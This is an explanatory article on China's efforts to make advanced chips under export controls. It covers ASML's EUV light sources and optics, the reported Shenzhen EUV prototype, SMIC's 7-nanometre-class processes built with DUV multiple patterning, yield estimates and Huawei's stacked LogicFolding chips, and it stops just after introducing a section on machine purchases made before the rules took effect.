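ASML's machine gets its light from molten tin. A generator shoots droplets about 25 microns across, roughly a third of the width of a human hair, through a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives the rate as 50,000 droplets a second, so they fly about 1.4 millimetres apart. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake. A much stronger pulse then turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Each tin atom loses up to 13, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light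 through an EUV scanner*. The plasma gives off a broad mix of radiation that includes the 13.5-nanometre light the machine needs.

The German company Trumpf makes the laser. According to Trumpf, it amplifies a weak pulse by a factor of more than 10,000 in five stages and reaches an average power of over 30 kilowatts. That works out to about 0.6 joules per droplet. Most of the energy is lost, and ASML's production sources deliver a few hundred watts of usable EUV light.

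A curved mirror called the collector gathers this light and sends it into the scanner, the part of the machine that exposes the wafer. The tin debris sprayed at the collector would ruin its surface, so a stream of gas turns stray tin into gaseous compounds and carries them away. In ASML's light sources, the collector typically lasts well over a year.

Air absorbs EUV light just as glass does, so the scanner's mirrors have to work in a near-vacuum. Many ordinary materials can't be used there because they release gases in a vacuum, according to *Making EUV*, ASML's own history of the project (Hofman, 2022). One set of mirrors shapes the beam and directs it at the mask, which is also reflective. A second set shrinks the image and projects it onto the wafer.

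Each mirror carries up to about 100 layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and reflects at most 70 per cent of the light, according to Zeiss. The losses multiply. ASML's standard design has four mirrors before the mask and six after it, so the share of light that survives all ten is at best:

**0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or just under 3 per cent**

If each mirror in a copy of ASML's machine reflected 60 per cent of the light, only about 0.6 per cent would get through, before a further loss at the mask. The copy would need a light source almost five times as strong as ASML's to expose wafers at the same speed. A country that falls short of ASML on either the mirrors or the light source therefore has to surpass it on the other.

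The mirrors also have to be so smooth that, by Zeiss's comparison, if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre. Each mirror takes months to make.

### The parts that are hardest to copy

ASML assembles EUV machines but depends on other companies for some of the most difficult parts. TMTPost's *厚度决定速度*, a Chinese article from 11 November 2026, describes the suppliers of the light source. Trumpf is the only supplier of the drive laser, which contains hundreds of thousands of parts and weighs more than 17 tonnes, and has a long-term exclusive agreement with ASML. Cymer, an American firm that ASML bought in 2013, developed the droplet generator and assembles the whole source. Zeiss makes the collector and every other mirror, and ASML owns 24.9 per cent of Zeiss's chip optics business. The Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes EUV sources, but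 for inspection rather than lithography.

ASML had more trouble with the light source than with the optics. Everyone had expected the optics to be the biggest problem, but Zeiss showed fairly early that it could make them. The source then fell years behind schedule, and customers complained in public. In China, the optics seem to be the bigger problem. Two people with knowledge of the Chinese project told Reuters that it lagged behind ASML largely because researchers had struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss. China has a large laser industry that can help with the source, but no optics company comparable to Zeiss.

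### The prototype in Shenzhen

According to the same two people, China finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced models are about the size of a school bus. The team tried and failed to match that size, then made the prototype many times larger to get more power. When Reuters published its investigation in December 2025, the machine was producing EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

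Some parts came from older ASML machines. Others came from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, where intermediary companies sometimes hid the final buyer. One of the two people and another source said that the prototype also contains export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. A team of around 100 recent graduates takes lithography components apart and puts them back together. A camera films each desk, and those who succeed earn a bonus.

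Reuters relies on unnamed sources for the machine's existence, the light it produces, the origin of its parts and both target dates. It found documents for some of the background, which fit the sources' account but don't show that the machine exists. Policy papers show that a government recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Patent filings show that a team under Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Auction listings show that buyers in China could still get older ASML lithography equipment in October 2025.

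Asia Times describes a commentary in the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, that dismissed the Reuters article as Western anxiety but did not deny that the laboratory existed. Asia Times also cites Chinese reports from March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen, with optics made by an institute in Changchun. One of Reuters' sources credits the same institute with getting the prototype's optical system to work. The two accounts may describe the same project or different ones, but the overlap makes it more likely that they have some basis in fact.

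If Reuters' sources are right, the ban on complete machines did not cover the people and parts that China could use instead. ASML says it cannot restrict where former employees work, and European privacy law limits how far it can track them. Their contracts forbid them to reveal its secrets, but that is hard to enforce from abroad. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, who then filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing. The US persons rule limits what Americans may do for advanced Chinese fabs, but the Dutch equipment orders have no similar rule for former ASML staff.

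The people who described the prototype also said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and held back Huawei's production of advanced chips. The Global Times said the controls had not slowed China. The anonymous sources are more believable here, since people close to the project have no obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' effect.

### What China showed in 2026

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the prototype had still made no chips in August 2026. On 9 October, WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, the chairman of Huawei's consumer business, had confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography. This gave the story a named senior source, where earlier sources had been anonymous and Huawei had not answered Reuters' questions ten months before. Yu gave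 no timetable, and his general statement doesn't confirm the Shenzhen machine.

The same month, the start-up Langdao Silex displayed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. The company was founded in 2024 and grew out of plasma research at Tsinghua University. By the company's own figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the source produces more than 15 watts, has 90 per cent domestic components and needs another three to five years before commercial use. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) notes that the figures come from a product page, and that nobody has verified whether the model on the page was the one on display.

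The figures are at least consistent with one another. The product page lists a 1,000-watt drive laser, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives a conversion efficiency above 2 per cent. At that efficiency the laser would produce at least 20 watts of EUV light, so a source that delivers 15 watts loses about a quarter of the light before it leaves the source.

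ASML's light sources are far stronger. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the company's most powerful industrial source produces 600 watts and that the company demonstrated 1,000 watts in February 2026. ASML's machines now process about 220 wafers an hour. The company expects 330 by 2030, according to CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026).

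| Light source | Year | EUV power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's first prototypes | 2006 | About 8 watts | 4 |
| Langdao Silex prototype | 2026 | Over 15 watts | None reported |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, according to Chinese media | 2025 | About 100 watts | None reported |
| ASML production source | 2018 | 250 watts | 125 |
| ASML's strongest production source | 2026 | 600 watts | About 220 |
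| ASML demonstration | 2026 | 1,000 watts | 330 expected by 2030 |

Langdao's 15-watt source has about one-fortieth of the power of ASML's best production model, assuming both companies measure it at the same point. If wafers per hour were proportional to power and the rest of the machine matched ASML's, 15 watts would be enough for six to eight wafers an hour. At Langdao's present efficiency, a 250-watt source would need a drive laser of about 17 kilowatts. More power also produces more heat and tin debris, which shorten the collector's life. Langdao lists over 100 hours of continuous operation, but chip factories run their machines around the clock all year. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names long-term stability and output power as the main engineering problems.

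TMTPost calls the Langdao source the first in which Chinese engineers have made the laser, tin droplets, collector, vacuum and controls work together. That can't be right if the Shenzhen machine has been producing light since early 2025. But the Langdao source is easier to check, because the company has exhibited it and published its specifications. Staff at the stand told TMTPost it is good enough for test exposures. A weak source can be useful for developing photoresists and inspecting masks, both of which a Chinese EUV process would need.

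Other Chinese teams are trying different methods. Lin Nan's group reported in a paper turning 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of about 5.5 per cent. It used a solid-state laser instead of the carbon dioxide laser in ASML's machines, which suits China's industrial strengths and avoids some patents. The Harbin group adds an electrical discharge to the laser. Analysts quoted by Asia Times doubt that this method can reach much higher power, so its 100 watts may be less promising than a comparison with Langdao's 15 watts suggests.

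### How long ASML took

Forecasts for China's EUV effort often start from how long ASML took to develop its machines. Reuters reported that ASML built its first working prototype in 2001 and took nearly two decades to get from there to commercial chips. But according to Hofman's account of ASML's history, the company began its EUV programme in 1997 and in 2001 assigned a small team to build a prototype. It shipped the first two prototypes in August 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State, after they met targets for imaging and overlay (ASML, 2006).

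The New York centre made test chips with its machine in the spring of 2008. ASML shipped a pre-production model to Samsung in 2010 and the first production model in 2013. Commercial products followed in 2019, when Samsung released a phone with a chip made using EUV. That was 18 years after the decision to build a prototype, 13 years after the delivery of the prototypes and 11 years after the first test chips.

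Developing EUV machines took ASML longer than it expected. In a presentation from before 2010, hosted by EUV Litho, the company planned a light source of over 100 watts for 2010 and over 250 watts for 2012. HardverFokusz.hu reports that ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018. Jos Benschop, who started the programme, admitted in 2019 that he had once predicted volume production for 2006. ASML had the best suppliers and the most experience and was still out by 13 years, so target dates from Langdao or the Chinese government deserve a good deal of caution.

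### Could China do it faster?

China has several advantages that ASML lacked, chiefly that EUV is now known to work. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was technically feasible and only a matter of time. In the 1980s and 1990s researchers considered several wavelengths, and ASML had to bet on EUV over rival methods that used beams of electrons or ions. A Chinese team can start with tin plasma at 13.5 nanometres, and some of its members have built such a source for ASML.

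China also seems to have assigned more people to EUV than ASML did. ASML had about 1,000 people working on its pre-production machine before 2010. Reuters' sources described thousands of engineers in a network of companies and institutes that Huawei coordinates, although some of them probably work on things other than the EUV machine.

A Chinese EUV machine can also be worth using even if it is worse than ASML's. TSMC or Samsung would buy an EUV machine only if it lowered their costs, whereas a Chinese fab would compare a domestic one with multiple patterning on DUV equipment. Going by ASML's figures for its 250-watt source, a 100-watt source might be enough for around 50 wafers an hour. SMIC might accept that rate, though no leading chipmaker outside China would.

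Other differences favour ASML, which could draw on American national laboratories, Zeiss and Trumpf. From 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC also helped pay for its research. China has to develop its own equivalent of each supplier at the same time. The prototype's salvaged parts don't solve this problem, because second-hand markets cannot supply a production line. In 2022, even ASML had trouble raising its output from 40 EUV systems a year to about 60, mainly because its suppliers could not provide enough parts.

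Making chips with EUV also takes more than a working machine. Chipmakers had to develop masks, photoresists and design software for it, and according to Benschop they needed one or two chip generations to learn to use it well. Chinese fabs have no EUV machines to practise on, so most of that learning cannot begin until a domestic one runs reliably.

The published forecasts are closer than they seem, partly because they concern different things. The dates of 2028 and 2030 refer to working chips from the prototype. Langdao's forecast of three to five years, or 2029 to 2031, applies only to mass production of a light source. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, and a prototype that has made no chips doesn't contradict that. The South Korean experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with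 ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects need to show results.

ASML's record makes the earlier dates less surprising, because the company needed less than two years to get from delivered prototypes to test chips. The Shenzhen machine has probably not reached the level of those prototypes yet, since Reuters' sources mentioned light but no printed patterns. If it does so at the end of 2026 and China then moves at ASML's pace, test chips would follow in 2028 and commercial products in late 2039. At twice that pace, the products would arrive in about 2033. The starting date is a guess, but on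 this estimate China could meet its 2028 target and still be many years from making EUV chips in quantity.

A first working chip by about 2030 is plausible. Volume production before the mid-2030s would require China to move roughly twice as fast as ASML did, with weaker optics and fewer suppliers. By the mid-2030s, the ban would have kept EUV out of Chinese mass production for some 15 years, if the Dutch government continues to refuse licences. A first chip would show that China can make the machine work, but a second and third machine built without salvaged parts would be a better sign that the ban was losing its effect.

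## SMIC's 7-nanometre chips made without EUV

SMIC never received the EUV machine it ordered in 2018, but by about mid-2021 it was shipping 7-nanometre-class chips made on immersion DUV machines with multiple patterning. It has since introduced two improved versions of the process.

### How multiple patterning divides the pitch

A single immersion exposure can print lines with a pitch, the distance from one line to the next, of about 76 nanometres in practice and 72 in theory. The finest wiring in a 7-nanometre chip has a pitch of around 40. The simplest way to reach that is to split the pattern between two masks, a method called litho-etch-litho-etch. The fab prints every second line, 80 nanometres apart, and etches these lines into a durable film called a hard mask. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the missing lines in the gaps and etches again. Adding a third round can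 reduce the pitch to a third of what a single exposure prints, and a fourth round can reduce it to a quarter.

The weakness of this method is that the machine can place the second set of lines slightly out of position. If the lines and gaps are both meant to be 20 nanometres wide, an overlay error of 3 nanometres leaves a gap of 23 on one side of each line and 17 on the other. Wires that are too close can short-circuit or interfere with each other. With three or four exposures, each has to line up with all the others.

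Self-aligned double patterning avoids much of this problem, because a thin film positions the extra lines instead of a second exposure:

1. The fab prints and etches temporary lines, called mandrels, 80 nanometres apart.
2. It deposits an even film over the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down, which removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves a strip, called a spacer, on each side wall.
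4. It removes the mandrels. Two spacers remain for each one, so there are now twice as many lines, 40 nanometres apart.
5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the trick, with the first spacers serving as mandrels for a second set. Lines printed 128 nanometres apart become lines 64 and then 32 nanometres apart. In general:

**final pitch = printed pitch / 2ⁿ, where n is the number of spacer rounds**

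The spacing depends on the width of the mandrels and the thickness of the film. If mandrels with an 80-nanometre pitch come out 2 nanometres too wide, the distance between finished lines alternates between 42 and 38 nanometres. Engineers call this pitch walking. A second round of spacers adds further errors.

Spacers also form closed loops around the mandrels, but a circuit needs separate wires of different lengths, so the fab must cut the lines with further exposures. Each cut has to hit the right line without damaging its neighbours. Published schemes for lines 40 nanometres apart use three masks for one layer, only one of which defines the lines.

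| Method | Exposures before cuts | Pitch divided by | Finest pitch with immersion DUV | Approximate relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 1 | 1 | 76 nm | 1 |
| Litho-etch, twice | 2 | 2 | 38 nm | 2.5 |
| Self-aligned double patterning | 1 | 2 | 38 nm | 2 |
| Litho-etch, three times | 3 | 3 | 25 nm | 3.5 |
| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | 1 | 4 | 19 nm | 3 |

On the same scale, a single EUV exposure costs about 4, more than quadruple patterning with DUV. These rough industry estimates probably overstate EUV's relative cost now that EUV machines run much faster, but they help explain why chipmakers with EUV still use multiple patterning on many layers. Multiple patterning causes the most difficulty when a chip needs it on layer after layer, because the errors accumulate and the fab runs short of machine time.

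An immersion machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour finishes only about 69 an hour on a layer that needs four passes. Self-aligned methods take fewer passes through the lithography machine but more deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement. Wafers therefore spend longer in the fab, and engineers wait longer to find out whether a change has improved the yield. Self-aligned methods also slightly weaken the effect of the Dutch overlay limits, because a machine with mediocre overlay can print good mandrels, though it will have more trouble placing the cuts.

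TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips with DUV alone before SMIC tried it. It started production of its first 7-nanometre process in 2017, using double patterning for metal lines 40 nanometres apart. A ban on EUV could not prevent such a process, though it could make one harder to improve.

### From a bitcoin miner to a phone

The first public evidence that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips came from a processor used in bitcoin mining. In July 2022 the trade-press report *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (2022) described TechInsights' teardown of the processor, which was made for MinerVa. SMIC had been shipping it for about a year. Based on its first images, TechInsights thought the process was a close copy of TSMC's 7-nanometre technology.

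A mining chip is an easy product to start with because it repeats one small calculating circuit many times and needs little memory. A phone processor, by contrast, combines many kinds of circuit with large blocks of dense memory. TechInsights called the mining chip a low-volume product and a possible stepping stone to a true 7-nanometre process, which would have scaled-down memory cells as well as logic.

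There was also some doubt about whether the chips should be called 7-nanometre. *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022) compared SMIC's process with TSMC's older 10-nanometre process. The gates, which switch the transistors, and the wires in the second metal layer had the same spacing in both, but SMIC's fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, were further apart. TechInsights' later *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* concluded that the chip did belong to the 7-nanometre class and had many similarities with TSMC's version. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since node names do not correspond to any particular measurement.

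SMIC was selling a 7-nanometre chip more than a year before the American rule of October 2022, so the rule came too late to keep SMIC from developing the process. It could still limit how far SMIC took the process and how many wafers it made. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* points out that such research takes years and that SMIC had been working on 7 nanometres for a long time.

Huawei removed most of the remaining doubt at the end of August 2023, when it released the Mate 60 Pro without announcing what chip was inside. TechInsights found a Kirin 9000S processor, designed by Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon and made by SMIC. The die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuit) measured 107 square millimetres. Its features were finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometre process and coarser than those of any 5-nanometre process the firm had seen. The analysts identified a second-generation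 7-nanometre process, known as N+2, from the spacing of the gates, the fins and the lowest metal layers. The miner had used N+1. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes N+2 as the most advanced process without EUV that the firm had found a Chinese foundry (a contract chipmaker) using commercially for a complete system-on-chip.

The chip was both a recovery and a step backwards for Huawei. TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 of 2020 on its 5-nanometre process, with a die of almost the same size, 105 square millimetres. Late that year, American restrictions aimed at Huawei cut it off from TSMC. It then sold flagship phones with 4G-only Qualcomm processors until SMIC could supply it. The new die had to fit its circuits into about the same area with a coarser process. Huawei evidently economised, since the part that runs AI programs went from three cores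 to two.

Progress then slowed for two years. Huawei's next processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, were still made on N+2. According to Sohail's *Huawei Kirin 9020 continues to use SMIC 7nm process*, TechInsights found that the 9020 used the same 7-nanometre technology as the 9010, not the 6-nanometre process reported in a leak, and that its die was 15 per cent larger. Huawei was adding features by using more silicon for each chip.

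### What the N+3 process changed

SMIC's next process appeared in late 2025, in the Kirin 9030 chip for Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies it as N+3, a scaled version of the 7-nanometre process that is meaningfully denser but still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

The most detailed public measurements come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut thin slices through the Kirin 9030 and examined them with an electron microscope. They did the same to a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a later, EUV-based process in TSMC's 7-nanometre family. The N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes they report, on the assumption that density changes in proportion to the area of a basic logic cell.

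| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a basic logic cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest metal layer (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Pitch of the next layer (M1) | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of the layer above (M2) | 42 nm | 40 nm | About 40 nm |
| Million transistors per square millimetre | About 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

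By this measure SMIC has passed TSMC's N6 in density without EUV. Density is about 22 per cent higher than in N+2, and most of the gain comes from shrinking the basic cell in both directions. SMIC uses only two fins per transistor. It also places the electrical contact directly above the working part of the gate instead of off to the side, which N6 does not do.

SMIC's M0 lines are spaced 32.5 nanometres apart, too close for double patterning. Their widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres, which suggests that SMIC used quadruple patterning. TSMC needed only double patterning for the corresponding layer. SMIC's M1 lines, spaced 38 nanometres apart, are at the practical limit for double patterning. Microscope images cannot show what kind of light was used to print a line, so the conclusion that SMIC used no EUV also depends on ASML never having sold an EUV machine to China.

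The M0 figure is smaller than the 36 nanometres in Intel's newest laptop processors, but that does not put SMIC ahead of Intel. M0 wires connect transistors within a single cell. How good a process is also depends on the layers above, the quality of the transistors and how much current leaks or turns into heat. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC offers one for density and another for speed.

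The finished chip lags much further behind in efficiency than in density. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 watt, or more than five times as much per watt. Apple's M1 from 2020 was already 57 per cent faster at about the same power. Some of the difference comes from Huawei's designs and some from the newer TSMC processes that Apple uses, so DUV does not explain all of it. But the combined result is what matters for a phone or a data centre. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) also contrasts progress in density with a large shortfall in efficiency.

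In 2020, Huawei was selling 5-nanometre chips made by TSMC. If SemiAnalysis's comparison is right, SMIC's best process in late 2025 had about 18 per cent fewer transistors per square millimetre than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. On density alone, that would put SMIC more than five years behind TSMC, which had since advanced two generations.

### Yield and cost

SMIC does not publish yields for these processes, so outside figures depend on leaks. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, citing unnamed people, that the yield of Huawei's newest AI processors had reached nearly 40 per cent, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. The newspaper had reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for chips of this class. Neither figure covers N+3, which came later.

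A simple model helps to interpret the yields. It assumes that fatal defects fall at random on the wafer, so that a larger die is more likely to catch one:

**yield = exp(−area × defect density)**

A large AI processor of this kind has a die of roughly 6.65 square centimetres. Solving the formula for the defect density gives:

- 20 per cent yield: −ln(0.20) / 6.65 ≈ 0.24 defects per square centimetre
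- 40 per cent yield: −ln(0.40) / 6.65 ≈ 0.14 defects per square centimetre

Doubling the yield therefore required cutting defects by about 43 per cent. A wafer holds about 80 complete dies of this size, so the number of good ones would rise from 16 to 32. If the wafer costs the same to process, the cost of each good die would halve. SMIC could double its output of good dies through practice alone, without another lithography machine.

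The same defect densities would matter much less for a phone chip. The model gives yields of about 77 and 86 per cent for the Kirin 9000S, which has an area of 1.07 square centimetres. A process can be good enough to supply millions of phones even if most of the large AI dies it produces are defective, so a successful phone is weak evidence of the ability to produce AI chips.

The model is imperfect because real defects cluster, some failures come from the design or from misaligned layers, and a company can sell a partly faulty chip with some of its cores switched off. A reported yield may also refer to the finished package instead of the bare die. The calculation is most useful for comparing die sizes and less reliable as a measurement of SMIC's fabs.

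These costs don't appear to be ruining SMIC. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's revenue rose 36.1 per cent from a year earlier and its net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million. It used 93.7 per cent of its capacity and told customers to expect higher prices. These figures include SMIC's many older chips, so its 7-nanometre lines could still be losing money. But because American chips are restricted, Chinese AI companies have few other suppliers, and SMIC can pass some of its costs on to them.

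### Did the controls fail at 7 nanometres?

The controls failed if their purpose was to keep Chinese companies from making 7-nanometre chips. SMIC had such a chip before the 2022 rules, had a better one in a mass-market phone within a year of them, and matched the density of an EUV process two years after that. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights said the phone's chip, the Kirin 9000S, showed how far China's industry had come without EUV, and he expected tighter restrictions in response.

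The knowledge may also be spreading beyond SMIC. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to the foundry group Hua Hong. Controls aimed at SMIC's factories would then have to cover Hua Hong too. Chinese chips don't need to equal TSMC's to be useful in phones, networks or military equipment, where a buyer may care more about secure supply than power consumption.

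Defenders of the controls can answer that how many chips SMIC can make matters more than whether it can make them at all. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. Controls on further machines make it harder for SMIC to add capacity, although it stocked up before some of the controls took effect.

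The evidence that the controls have had an effect is that chips are in short supply and SMIC's process needs quadruple patterning where TSMC's needed double. The shortage alone doesn't prove it, since AI companies everywhere want more chips than they can get. With EUV machines, SMIC could have made the same layers in fewer steps and probably with better yield. It is uncertain how many more chips SMIC would have produced, because it would also have needed time to learn to use EUV.

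High cost per chip is a weaker constraint than low volume. A higher price deters commercial buyers who have an alternative, but Huawei has no access to TSMC, and the Chinese government wants a domestic supply. Poor yield hurts them mainly by leaving them with fewer chips. More machines and more practice can both reduce that shortage, so the constraint on volume could ease without a breakthrough in EUV.

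The controls have limited SMIC's capability more effectively at the next node, 5 nanometres. By December 2026 no public teardown had found a SMIC chip with the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, six years after Huawei sold phones with chips made on that process. The controls have not kept China at a fixed node, but they have so far kept SMIC from catching up with the leading chipmakers by shrinking transistors in the usual way.

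### How much further DUV can go

Quadruple patterning could in principle produce lines 19 nanometres apart, far closer than anything in N+3, so SMIC will run into other limits before the resolution of repeated lines. It also has to cut those lines in the right places and connect them through tiny vertical holes, called vias, that spacers alone cannot position. As more layers need these steps, the room for error in each layer shrinks.

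Ahmad and Wagner work out what the next two steps might look like. For a process they call N+4, SMIC would shrink the height of the basic cell from 228 to 198 nanometres and the gate pitch from 57 to 54. M2 would move to about 35 nanometres, beyond the reach of double patterning, and M1 would probably need quadruple patterning as well unless SMIC accepted fewer wires. Density depends on the area of the cell, so it would rise to:

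**113.4 × (228 × 57) / (198 × 54) ≈ 138 million transistors per square millimetre**

That is about the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Each change is plausible by itself, but SMIC would have to make them all work together, and the analysts expect this step to take longer than the one from N+2 to N+3. That one took a little over two years, judging by when phones with the chips were released. Even at the same pace, N+4 would not reach customers until about the beginning of 2028.

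A further process, N+5, would move the power supply to the back of the wafer, freeing space for signal wires on the front. The fab would have to thin the wafer, align new patterns from the back and connect them to transistors that are no longer directly visible. N+5's estimated density is about 164 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to the less dense of the two cell types in Intel's current 18A process. The analysts see little to gain from shrinking with DUV after that.

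A Chinese "5-nanometre" chip made without EUV is quite likely, and one with a smaller number in its name is possible. Some engineers argue that DUV could stretch to 3 nanometres, and that below that even EUV needs multiple patterning, which would narrow the difference in how many masks the two methods need. But a fab with EUV would start with lines about 30 nanometres apart and halve that spacing once, while a fab with DUV would start at about 76 nanometres and have to halve it twice. SMIC would also need multiple patterning on many layers, while its rivals need it on a few, and it already uses quadruple patterning on layers where they began with double patterning.

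### Stacking instead of shrinking

Huawei is trying to improve its chips without EUV by stacking circuits on top of one another, which shortens the path signals travel. It calls this method LogicFolding. In May 2026 He Tingbo, the head of its chip business, presented what the company calls the tau scaling law, which measures progress by how quickly signals travel and is named after the Greek letter engineers use for a time delay. Caixin Global's *Huawei targets 1.4-nanometer chip performance by 2031 with new design architecture* (2026) reports that Huawei expects to match the performance of a 1.4-nanometre chip by 2031. According to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), making such chips in large quantities would go against the industry's consensus that EUV is needed.

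Long wires slow a chip down and waste power, because the signal needs amplifiers along the way. If a designer splits a processor core between two dies and bonds them face to face, circuits that would be far apart on a flat chip can sit one above the other. The core can then run faster, or at the same speed on a lower voltage. Stacking itself is old, and Caixin Global's *Huawei's chip design vision faces reality check* (2026) reports that Nvidia and TSMC responded that the industry had used it for a decade. Ahmad and Wagner think Huawei's version is more aggressive than AMD's stacked cache, because it divides individual logic blocks between dies instead of just adding memory.

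The first product arrived on 1 October 2026, when Huawei launched the Mate 90 phones, whose top models use the Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes how the Chinese video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open. An upper die holds most of the computing circuits, and a lower one holds much of the cache and the connections to the outside. Copper contacts join the two dies. About 80,000 vertical connections link the chip to the base of the package and, with the clearance around them, take up about 8 per cent of the lower die's usable area. Geekerwan identified the upper die as N+3 and the lower as N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

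Huawei claims a 55 per cent rise in transistor density on the same process node for its Kirin 9050 Pro, according to Li (2026), *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*. It also claims power cuts of 66 per cent for the AI part of the chip, 58 per cent for graphics and 41 per cent for the fastest processor cores. The power figures compare the chips at equal performance, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first photographs of the dies. The report also cites an estimate from the research firm Bernstein that Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips had shrunk from about four years to three.

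Huawei says transistor density rose from 155 million per square millimetre in its flat chip to 238 million in its stacked one, but it counts the transistors on both dies and the area of only one. The photographs show two dies of about 121 square millimetres each. Dividing by the area of both dies gives 119 million, which is lower than the flat chip's density. A fair comparison would also include competitors' stacked chips. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that an AMD accelerator due in 2026 would reach 460 million by Huawei's method, while Huawei's roadmap reaches 295 million in 2031.

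The roadmap's later targets also depend on more than stacking. It calls for the fastest core to go from 2.75 gigahertz in the Kirin 9030 to about 5 gigahertz in 2031, but as of June 2026 Huawei's test chips had reached only 3.39. The increase in density planned for 2031 would need a third layer of logic, some use of EUV, or much finer DUV patterning.

Heat and yield are the main practical problems. The upper and lower dies warm each other, and a fault in either can ruin the pair. At the defect densities calculated above, about 75 to 85 per cent of 1.21-square-centimetre dies would work. If Huawei bonded untested dies, about 56 to 72 per cent of the pairs would work, before any losses from bonding. Testing the dies first would avoid much of that waste. Huawei has put the chip only in the Mate 90 Pro Max and more expensive models, which an analyst cited by IT之家 takes as a sign that the finished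 package's yield may still be low.

LogicFolding gives Huawei a better chip from the machines that China already has, but stacking two dies also uses more of the wafers that SMIC is short of. Together the dies have about 241 square millimetres of silicon, over 70 per cent more than the Kirin 9030 Pro, which has about 140. Half of the stacked silicon can come from the older N+2 process, which eases the burden a little, but both processes are in the 7-nanometre class and need immersion machines and multiple patterning. Huawei's Richard Yu told reporters before the launch that the company still faced constraints (AsiaOne, *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*, 2026).

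## Buying machines before the rules took effect

SMIC could keep improving its chips without EUV because it already had immersion DUV machines. Chinese chipmakers bought many of these machines after learning that restrictions were coming. Washington restricted American sales on 7 October 2022. The Dutch government published its order on immersion machines on 30 June 2023, and the order took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American rule.

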